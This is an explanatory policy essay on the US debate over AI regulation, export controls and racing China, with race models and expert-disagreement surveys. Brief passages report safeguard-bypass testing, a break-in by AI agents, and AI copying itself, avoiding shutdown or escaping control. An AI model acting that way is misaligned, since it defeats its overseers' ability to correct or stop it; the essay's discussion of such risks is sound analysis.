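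Neither bill has passed. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that only a third bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, had a chance of passing before 2027.

### Would the industry capture the regulator?

Regulators depend on companies for information, and some officials hope to work for those companies later. Companies also draft laws, as Anthropic did. When Amodei published his framework in June, Axios expected Anthropic to be accused of regulatory capture, and Sacks made that accusation in September.

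The FRONTIER Act would put most of the cost on the richest developers, since only those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. A verifier that stopped being independent could lose its licence, and Congress's auditors would report on this problem every year.

But the exemptions that protect newcomers from regulatory capture by the leading companies also weaken safety. A start-up that spent $20 billion on training and had no sales would face only the lightest duties, because the stricter tiers also require revenue. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though better algorithms will make smaller training runs more dangerous.

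Supporters of regulation can also point out that without a regulator, companies write their own rules, which is roughly what people fear from regulatory capture.

### Do officials know enough?

CAISI's reports on Chinese models show that the American government employs people who can test frontier AI. Anthropic says that government testers also helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch, and that CAISI's researchers later agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had the right experts in June, but it is unclear how much they influenced the decision.

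Officials also had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with several other companies. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attacker needs to use it, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first measure, though a regulator could reject that account if it explained why.

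Licensed verifiers would give the government access to expertise it lacks, but officials would still need to know enough to tell a good verifier from a bad one. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, which depends on thresholds and assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

### Could a government abuse the power?

A licensing system could be easier to abuse than the powers officials used against Anthropic. The June order and the Pentagon's designation were disputed in public, and a company could challenge both in court. Officials who issue licences could delay a critic's application, or hint that a chatbot should describe the president more favourably. Companies with billions of dollars that depend on an approval might well comply quietly.

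The usual answer is to limit the power by law. Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the FRONTIER Act has several, including written reasons, a hearing and court review. But courts can be slow. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products ran out about three weeks before the court ruled. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit may protect companies better, since an order lapses unless officials make a new case for it.

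### Which government?

Many democracies give their central banks some independence so that a leader can't cut interest rates to win an election. A country could set up an AI regulator in a similar way, with members who serve fixed terms, publish their standards and lose their jobs only for misconduct. Someone can trust a body like that without trusting the current president.

None of the American proposals goes that far. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, would appoint the main regulator and issue the emergency orders. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a secret test. Anthropic's draft relies most on officials a president can't dismiss, because it leaves the decision to federal judges. Legal protection from dismissal may not be enough, though. In 2025 Trump dismissed the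 two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law creating it allowed removal only for cause.

Two hypothetical voters, Ana and Ben, both said in 2024 that the government should license frontier models. Ana wanted an independent regulator, while Ben trusted President Biden's appointees. After Trump returned to office, Ben turned against licensing and Ana did not. A survey that asked only whether "the government" should license AI would record Ben as having changed his mind about AI, when he was reacting to the change of administration.

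## Why do others say the first duty is to stay ahead of China?

Supporters of the race position care more about which country has the best AI than about whether companies or regulators should control it within a country. They can admit that American companies are careless and American officials clumsy, and still think the Chinese government would do worse with the same technology.

### Four premises

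The argument depends on four claims:

1. AI will decide which countries are powerful.
2. A country that gets ahead can stay ahead.
3. China will keep going whatever America does.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than anything haste might cause.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI might decide national power. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country's workforce will depend partly on how many chips it has to run them. AI might also help invent decisive weapons, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks an enemy's infrastructure in one attack, or a way to locate every nuclear submarine. The first country to do all this might gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence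 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

The case for a lasting lead is that AI progress compounds. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better training methods and use its models to help build their successors. Anthropic thinks America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But a critique of the race idea in Lawfare points out that AI knowledge leaks and is easy to copy. The Commerce Department estimated that a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was only about eight months behind, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Anthropic blames the small gap on distillation and on loopholes in the chip controls. If that is right, the leader can stay ahead only while it can stop others from copying its advances.

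China's leaders treat AI as important. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was "a strategic technology" and that China must master advanced chips. But in the same speech he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". We can infer from the speech that China wants to compete, but not whether it would refuse a deal that treated both countries equally.

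Dictatorships have always needed people to do the watching and arresting. Anthropic fears a Chinese victory mainly because AI could do that work instead, making repression possible on a much larger scale. This is a good reason to prefer an American victory, but only if the winner can control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might end up in charge, whichever country had built it. They also warn that America could start a race and lose it, and that a country that feared falling behind for good could start a war.

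### Build faster at home

The White House gave its July 2025 AI Action Plan the tagline "Winning the Race", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the plan calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It also discourages states from regulating AI.

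Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, wants to put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety. At a conference described in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, he argued that AI will mostly reflect the values of whichever country wins. He has introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from regulations.

At the same conference, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said he measured success by market share. David Sacks has said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that standard, selling American chips in China can help America win.

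This is closer to ordinary trade rivalry than to a contest for superintelligence. Krishnan has called the idea that AI will soon match people at nearly everything "a distraction". If he is right, America has less to fear from runaway AI or a sudden Chinese breakthrough. But it also has less reason to accept serious risks for the sake of speed, because a country can recover from losing some market share.

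Safety rules might not slow America down much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and America has far more than China. This is a convincing reply to people who oppose testing or disclosure rules because of China. It doesn't help supporters of a long pause, because a pause would stop America from using that computing power to train models.

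### Hold China back and keep the safety rules

Amodei and many supporters of export controls would rather slow China than weaken safety rules at home. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

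Anthropic also argues that a bigger lead would make AI safer. If Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. With a lead of a year or more, a company could spend some of that time on safety. This is how Amodei could support binding audits in his June essay while also describing AI as a strategic weapon. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compares this combination to Cold War thinking.

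An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, agrees that America should beat China but accuses Anthropic of using the rivalry to justify rules that would protect its own market position. Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors can't buy chips, but it would also have to follow the safety rules it proposes.

Getting from restriction to agreement is a harder problem. Anthropic believes safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. During Trump's visit to China in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a protocol on AI safety was possible only because America had the lead. But a Chinese official might reasonably see a deal on those terms as a promise to stay behind.

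### Deter anyone who gets too far ahead

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They warn that a race for dominance endangers every country, including the one in front.

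Their reasoning starts from what a rival would do. Suppose American spies learn that China is close to building a superintelligence. America would be in danger whether or not China could control it, so America would have a strong reason to stop the project. China would have the same reason to stop an American one. China could begin by secretly spoiling the training, then attack the data centre with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb it. If both governments expect this, neither should try to get so far ahead.

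Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers. They want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them. America would still compete by making more of its own chips and using AI in its economy and armed forces.

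Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, also accept strikes on data centres as a last resort to enforce a treaty. Under deterrence there may be no treaty, so each government has to decide for itself when the other has gone too far. That is hard to judge because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missiles, which spies can count. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if data centres become very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains. Threatening to start a war over a software project, they argue, is either hard to believe or extremely dangerous.

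### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

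In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are. With an enmity of 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, the maximum, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, the maximum capability is 2, enmity is 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All five begin with total safety. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning goes up by half a point. Because losing is worth nothing to the team, this raises its expected value by half a point. The cut also adds a point of disaster risk, but this matters only in the one race in five that the team would have won anyway, so it lowers the team's expected value by 0.2 points.

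Each of the five teams therefore gains by cutting safety. They stop at a safety level of 0.4, where another cut would lose them as much as it gained. At that level, the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, each would win half the time, so even the first cut would lose them as much as it gained, and both would stay completely safe.

The table shows the chance of disaster, worked out from the model's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

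| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous in every column when teams know more about their own or their rivals' strength. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay in front. Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous here, though there are exceptions. It can reduce the risk if capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to take risks.

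The model gives some support to Amodei's argument for a large lead. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one that is 1 ahead can be completely safe.

But in the model, believing that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe can also make the race more dangerous for everyone who believes it, even if they are right. This belief corresponds to an enmity of 1, and halving that in the two-team race with full information reduces the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

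The model leaves out treaties, sabotage and spying, so it can't show whether deterrence would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to see more of each other's AI projects. In the model, sharing this information would increase the danger, but in reality governments also need it to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a more recent study, also suggests that losing ground is dangerous, because it leads players to develop AI unsafely. The paper also calculates what happens when each of two players must be either always safe or always unsafe. With the experiment's payoffs, both being safe is stable only if the maximum risk of disaster from being unsafe is above about 52%, while both being unsafe is stable until that risk reaches about 92%. Between those figures, a player's best choice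 depends on what it expects the other to do, so two players who would both be better off being safe can still end up racing.

### Trump rejects a slowdown

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep America's lead over China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said "won't happen".

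The next day Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that robots would not take over the world and called the warnings "a hoax", according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). On social media, he asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "strong and smart" president.

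Trump denied that there was much risk of catastrophe, so he did not argue that beating China was worth taking that risk. His answer therefore won't persuade anyone who takes the danger seriously, even if they are just as worried about China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, support competition but treat loss of control as a threat to national security.

The Chinese government responded in much the same way. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". People in China also suspected that a slowdown was meant to preserve America's lead. Amodei had given them some reason to, since he wanted both a joint speed limit and a ban on selling China advanced chips. But Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, said Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on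 the safety of frontier models. Both governments had rejected the slowdown before Trump and Xi met on 24 September.

### Chip controls in late 2026

Trump's policy on chips has been looser than his talk of winning suggests. In April 2025 he restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but his administration let them resume a few months later. It also planned to take 15% of the revenue from chip sales to China. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip there (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

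Nvidia's H200 chip has hardly sold in China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that sales there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. This complicates both sides' arguments. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", but China had bought very little of it. Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, but the H200 can't keep Chinese companies dependent on America if few of them buy it.

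Congress is now trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes three measures on chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House could vote on the bill within days. Its measures would:

- **Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.** Blackwell is a generation ahead of the H200, which the government could still allow case by case, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress would also get more power over future exports of advanced chips.
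- **Require companies to track their chips**, so that officials can find out when smugglers take them to China through other countries.
- **Push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.** In the Senate version that Roll Call describes, America would apply its own controls to foreign companies if their governments refused. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the most important machines. Lawmakers have since softened this measure.

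The bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, because a Chinese company doesn't need to import a chip if it can rent one in another country.

These measures have supporters in both parties. A House committee approved a version of the tracking bill by 42 votes to none. The main opposition comes from industry. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google told Congress that tracking would make foreign customers think American products "cannot be trusted". Anthropic was an exception to this lobbying. Both sides say they are trying to beat China, but one wants to spread American technology and the other wants to withhold it, so they can't both get their way on chips.

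### Who promoted the race story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim have studied how American companies used the idea of a race with China. Transformer's article draws largely on their work and gives examples from nearly a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China.

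In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration for its Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Every proposal came with a reference to China, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

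Some of the people and think tanks behind Biden's export controls on chips received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that has close links to Anthropic. The article discloses that the foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, makes a similar argument in *AI Arms Race 2.0*. It calls the race a "critical asset" for American AI companies, because it brings them government support and makes regulation look like an attack on the national interest. Opponents used the race as an argument against a federal privacy law and a package of competition reforms in 2022. But politicians who believe in the race don't always do what the industry wants. AI Now notes that the race has also hurt some companies, since chip controls closed off a large market to Nvidia.

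### What is China trying to do?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the idea of a race for global dominance began as a fiction. In his view, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the contest to build human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

China's official plans partly support his view. Its AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention human-level AI or superintelligence. It focuses on bringing AI into many industries to help the economy and deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state attempt to build such systems would probably require. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China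 "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build human-level AI, and a government can change its plans faster than other countries can respond. Anthropic reads the AI+ Initiative as evidence of competition, because a country that puts AI into its factories and army first could gain an advantage even with slightly weaker models. So the documents are good evidence against the claim that China is rushing to build superintelligence, but not against a rivalry over economic and military power.

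### A useful story can still be true

Supporters of the race position can accept all the evidence about lobbying and still say it doesn't prove them wrong, because a company that profits from warning about China may be warning about a real threat. Evidence about Chinese AI also comes from people with nothing to sell, such as the government testers who found that a Chinese open model had nearly caught up with a recent American one at hacking.

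The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify every policy that companies defend by mentioning China. Even if the rivalry is real, each policy has to help America compete. Chip controls might do that by leaving China with less computing power. The case for a general exemption from safety testing is much weaker, particularly if America's lead depends mostly on chips.

Describing AI as a race may also make China more of a rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that this language was dangerous and suggested looking for descriptions that would encourage cooperation. The 2025 Action Plan begins by saying that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who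 were arguing for safety guardrails. If such people lose influence because of what America says, China may become more like the rival that American supporters of the race already think it is.

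## Which beliefs separate the five positions, and can one person hold several?

Someone who wants to ban superintelligence and someone who wants America to build it first may agree that it would be the most powerful technology in history. They disagree about whether anyone could control it and what China would do if America stopped. The table compares the beliefs that usually go with each position. The last column lists evidence that ought to make a fair-minded supporter reconsider.

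| Position | How dangerous is advanced AI? | Who can be trusted? | Most feared failure | What should change a supporter's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody can yet control AI smarter than people | Nobody to build it, but inspectors to stop others | AI escapes control for good | Tests that reliably predict how new models behave in real use, or clear signs that nobody can enforce a ban |
| Release | Society can cope with most misuse | Many independent developers and users | A few companies or officials control AI | An open model lets amateurs do mass harm that defences fail to stop |
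| Trust companies | Serious, but engineers can manage it | Developers, who know their own systems | Slow or ignorant rules block useful work | Companies repeatedly release models over their own staff's safety objections |
| Trust government | Serious, above all for people outside the company | Officials whose powers the law limits | A company takes a profitable risk with other people's lives | Officials use their powers against critics, or keep missing dangers that developers catch |
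| Race | It depends on who controls it | One's own country | A hostile government gets the best AI first | China keeps to a limit that inspectors can check, or a lead turns out to bring little lasting power |

The ban and release positions depend most on how dangerous AI is. A ban makes little sense if developers can already control what they build, while open release makes little sense if one download could start a pandemic. The other three positions depend more on trust, so an event can weaken them without changing anyone's view of the technology. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, for example, gave people a reason to trust officials less, whatever they thought of the company's models.

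### Racing or pausing: an illustrative sum

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on each belief. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the method. They are not estimates. Four quantities matter:

- *a* is the chance of a catastrophe if one's own country races.
- *b* is the chance of a catastrophe if a rival builds the AI alone.
- *d* is the harm done if the rival wins with an AI it can control, as a share of the harm from a catastrophe.
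- *r* is the chance that the rival carries on if one's own country pauses.

If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, racing has an expected loss of *a*, the probability that it leads to catastrophe. If the country pauses and the rival stops too, nothing is lost. If the rival carries on, which has probability *r*, there is a catastrophe with probability *b*, and otherwise the rival wins, which is a loss of *d*. The expected loss from pausing is *r*(*b* + (1 − *b*)*d*).

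If *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and *d* is 0.2, the loss is 0.1 from racing and 0.28*r* from pausing, so pausing is better only if *r* is below about 0.36. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5 and *d* is still 0.2, the losses are 0.5 and 0.6*r*, and pausing is better if *r* is below about 0.83. The table gives the threshold for other values.

| Chance of catastrophe, whoever builds the AI | Rival's victory costs 0.05 | Rival's victory costs 0.2 | Rival's victory costs 0.5 |
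|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe should pause only if they are almost certain that China would stop too. Someone who puts the chance at 50% and sees a Chinese victory as a small loss should pause even if China will very probably carry on. If AI is equally dangerous in anyone's hands, a country that races against a determined rival gains only protection from that rival's rule, and that protection is worth less the more likely a catastrophe is.

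Racing looks better if the rival would be more careless. With *a* at 0.1, *b* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.36 to about 0.23.

### A company or a regulator?

The same method works for the choice between trusting companies and trusting government. Suppose a new model has a 0.1 chance of causing a catastrophe. The company's precautions would cut that by a fifth, to 0.08. A regulator would halve it, to 0.05, but officials might abuse their power. The regulator is the better choice only if the expected harm from abuse is less than 0.03 times the harm of a catastrophe.

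Suppose the original risk of catastrophe is 0.1 and the regulator might commit an abuse one-fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Counting a catastrophe as 1, a 10% chance of abuse gives an expected harm of 0.02, and the regulator is the better choice. At a 20% chance, the expected harm rises to 0.04 and the company becomes the better choice. If the original risk is 0.5, however, the regulator is still the better choice with an expected harm of up to 0.15. Two people who distrust officials equally can therefore disagree about licensing because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

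The result also depends on how effective the regulator is. If it cut the risk by only a quarter, the remaining risk would be 0.075, and almost any abuse would make the regulator worse than the company.

People who favour open release would object that the company can abuse its power too. If that risk adds 0.02 to the company's side, the limit for the regulator rises to 0.05. Many of them would prefer a third option, in which neither the company nor the regulator has the power to abuse.

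### What the sums leave out

*r* is fixed in the first sum, but a country can change it. Racing may convince a rival that it must race too, while a treaty with inspections could make the rival more likely to stop. The risk from racing can also change. In the Armstrong–Bostrom–Shulman model, for example, the teams choose how careful to be.

The sum also assumes that a country that races will win, and it leaves out AI's possible benefits. If a pause caused a loss of 0.02 through delayed medicines and lost income, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.36 to about 0.29. A government also has other options besides racing and pausing, such as slowing its rival down or racing with strict safety rules.

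The hardest problem is that nobody knows the inputs. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have one on three others. Someone could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, because only one star is certain, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability can mislead. Someone who can say only that *a* and *b* are between 0.01 and 0.5 gets a threshold between 0.05 and 0.83 when *d* is 0.2. That range covers most of the values of *r* that anyone argues about, so this person can't use the sum to decide what to do.

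### Why do experts disagree so much about the risk?

Published estimates vary even more than that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, from 0% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). It puts Altman, Amodei and Musk at about 10–25% and notes that all three keep building AI.

That can be consistent. With *a*, *b* and *d* all at 0.2, racing is better whenever *r* is above about 0.56, and the head of a company may well think its rivals are more likely than that to carry on. Some people who want a ban would also put the danger at 20%, but they disagree with the executives about whether anyone can get the rivals to stop.

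The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together for eight weeks to find out why their estimates differed so much. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The 11 concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

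At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Some of even this small change had little to do with argument, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4 came out.

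Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best test questions the participants identified was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

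The groups disagreed much more about what would happen after that. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of some kind of very bad outcome over the next thousand years, including a huge fall in population or well-being, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

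The two groups reached these dates from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. July's break-in by OpenAI's agents is that kind of evidence, though it fell well short of showing agents that nobody could shut down.

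If we use the final medians for *a* and *b* and set *d* to 0.2, the concerned group should pause if *r* is below about 0.56, and the sceptics only if it is below about 0.006. The comparison is rough because participants estimated the total risk by 2100, not the risk from racing. One sceptic, however, thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". That is reasonable for precautions such as testing, which are worth taking at either figure, but harder to defend for a pause that might let a rival win.

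Superforecasters have since come closer to AI experts on how much AI will matter. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a larger panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be bigger still. Superforecasters gave 34% and about 32%. The two groups could still disagree about the danger, because a technology can transform society without threatening to end it.

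Values seem to play a small part in the argument about extinction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the claims underlying each disagreement. About 40% of these claims were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were value judgements.

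LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but their predictions differ. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after the first serious failure. People who argued about AI companions more often disagreed about values, such as whether a friendship with a machine can count as a real one.

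Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes, whereas disagreements about values need negotiation. However, the 2023 project suggests that much of the evidence on extinction will arrive late, perhaps after governments have had to decide. The podcast study also covers arguments about risk, not policy. Two guests who agreed on the risk might still put very different values on *d*, how bad it would be to live in a world led by China, which is partly a moral judgement.

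Experts' beliefs about AI also differ by background. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users can always switch off, while the other expects advanced AI to act on goals of its own, including keeping itself running. When rating the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9.

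The least worried respondents also knew least about ideas from safety research. Field takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study these concepts, so their worry could explain their knowledge. Only 10% of those he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, came from a single fellowship programme. The survey also suggests some common ground, since at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks (43% agreed) and that technical researchers should be concerned about them (77% agreed).

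Many experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Do people divide into these five groups?

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and later published 10,068 replies. For the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the replies closely and used a language model to sort the full set. The model discarded 485 as off-topic, unserious or vague. It gave each of the other 9,583 a main label from a list of six worldviews, and gave nearly all of them a second label. The table matches each worldview to the nearest of the five positions.

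| Worldview | Main concern | Nearest position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed and few rules | Trust companies, race | OpenAI, Meta |
| Responsible AI advocate | Fairness and transparency, often through voluntary standards | Trust companies | IBM, Microsoft |
| Open AI innovator | Open models and shared data | Release | Meta, IBM |
| Safety advocate | Preventing catastrophes | Trust government | Anthropic |
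| Public interest AI | Rights, equality and the people AI harms | Trust government, in part | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| National security hawk | AI as a source of national power | Race | Anthropic, Amazon |

Several organisations appear under more than one position. Anthropic asked for compulsory testing of models that might threaten national security and for tighter export controls. Meta wanted fewer state laws and the freedom to publish its models abroad, and it argued that restricting open weights would help China. Both companies were therefore worried about China, but they drew opposite conclusions about openness.

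The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fits none of the five positions well. It wants enforceable rules, but many of them would restrain the government, including its use of AI in policing. People who think mainly about discrimination or surveillance may not care much which company or country builds the most powerful model.

The companies' own words are better evidence than the model's labels. The model had to give every reply two labels, so the totals can't be used to count the people who hold mixed views. When the researchers tried a second language model, about 85% of its worldview labels matched the first model's, but both could have made the same mistakes. Few people answer a government request for comments, and those who do tend to care a great deal, so Carvão and colleagues go too far when they call the replies a representative snapshot of American opinion.

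The list also has no label for people who want to stop AI. One of the discarded comments said AI had "no place in the future of America". Another 463 replies never got a valid second label. Many of those rejected the current direction of AI altogether, mainly because they saw training on creative work as theft, and some called for a halt. The analysis probably understates how common outright opposition was.

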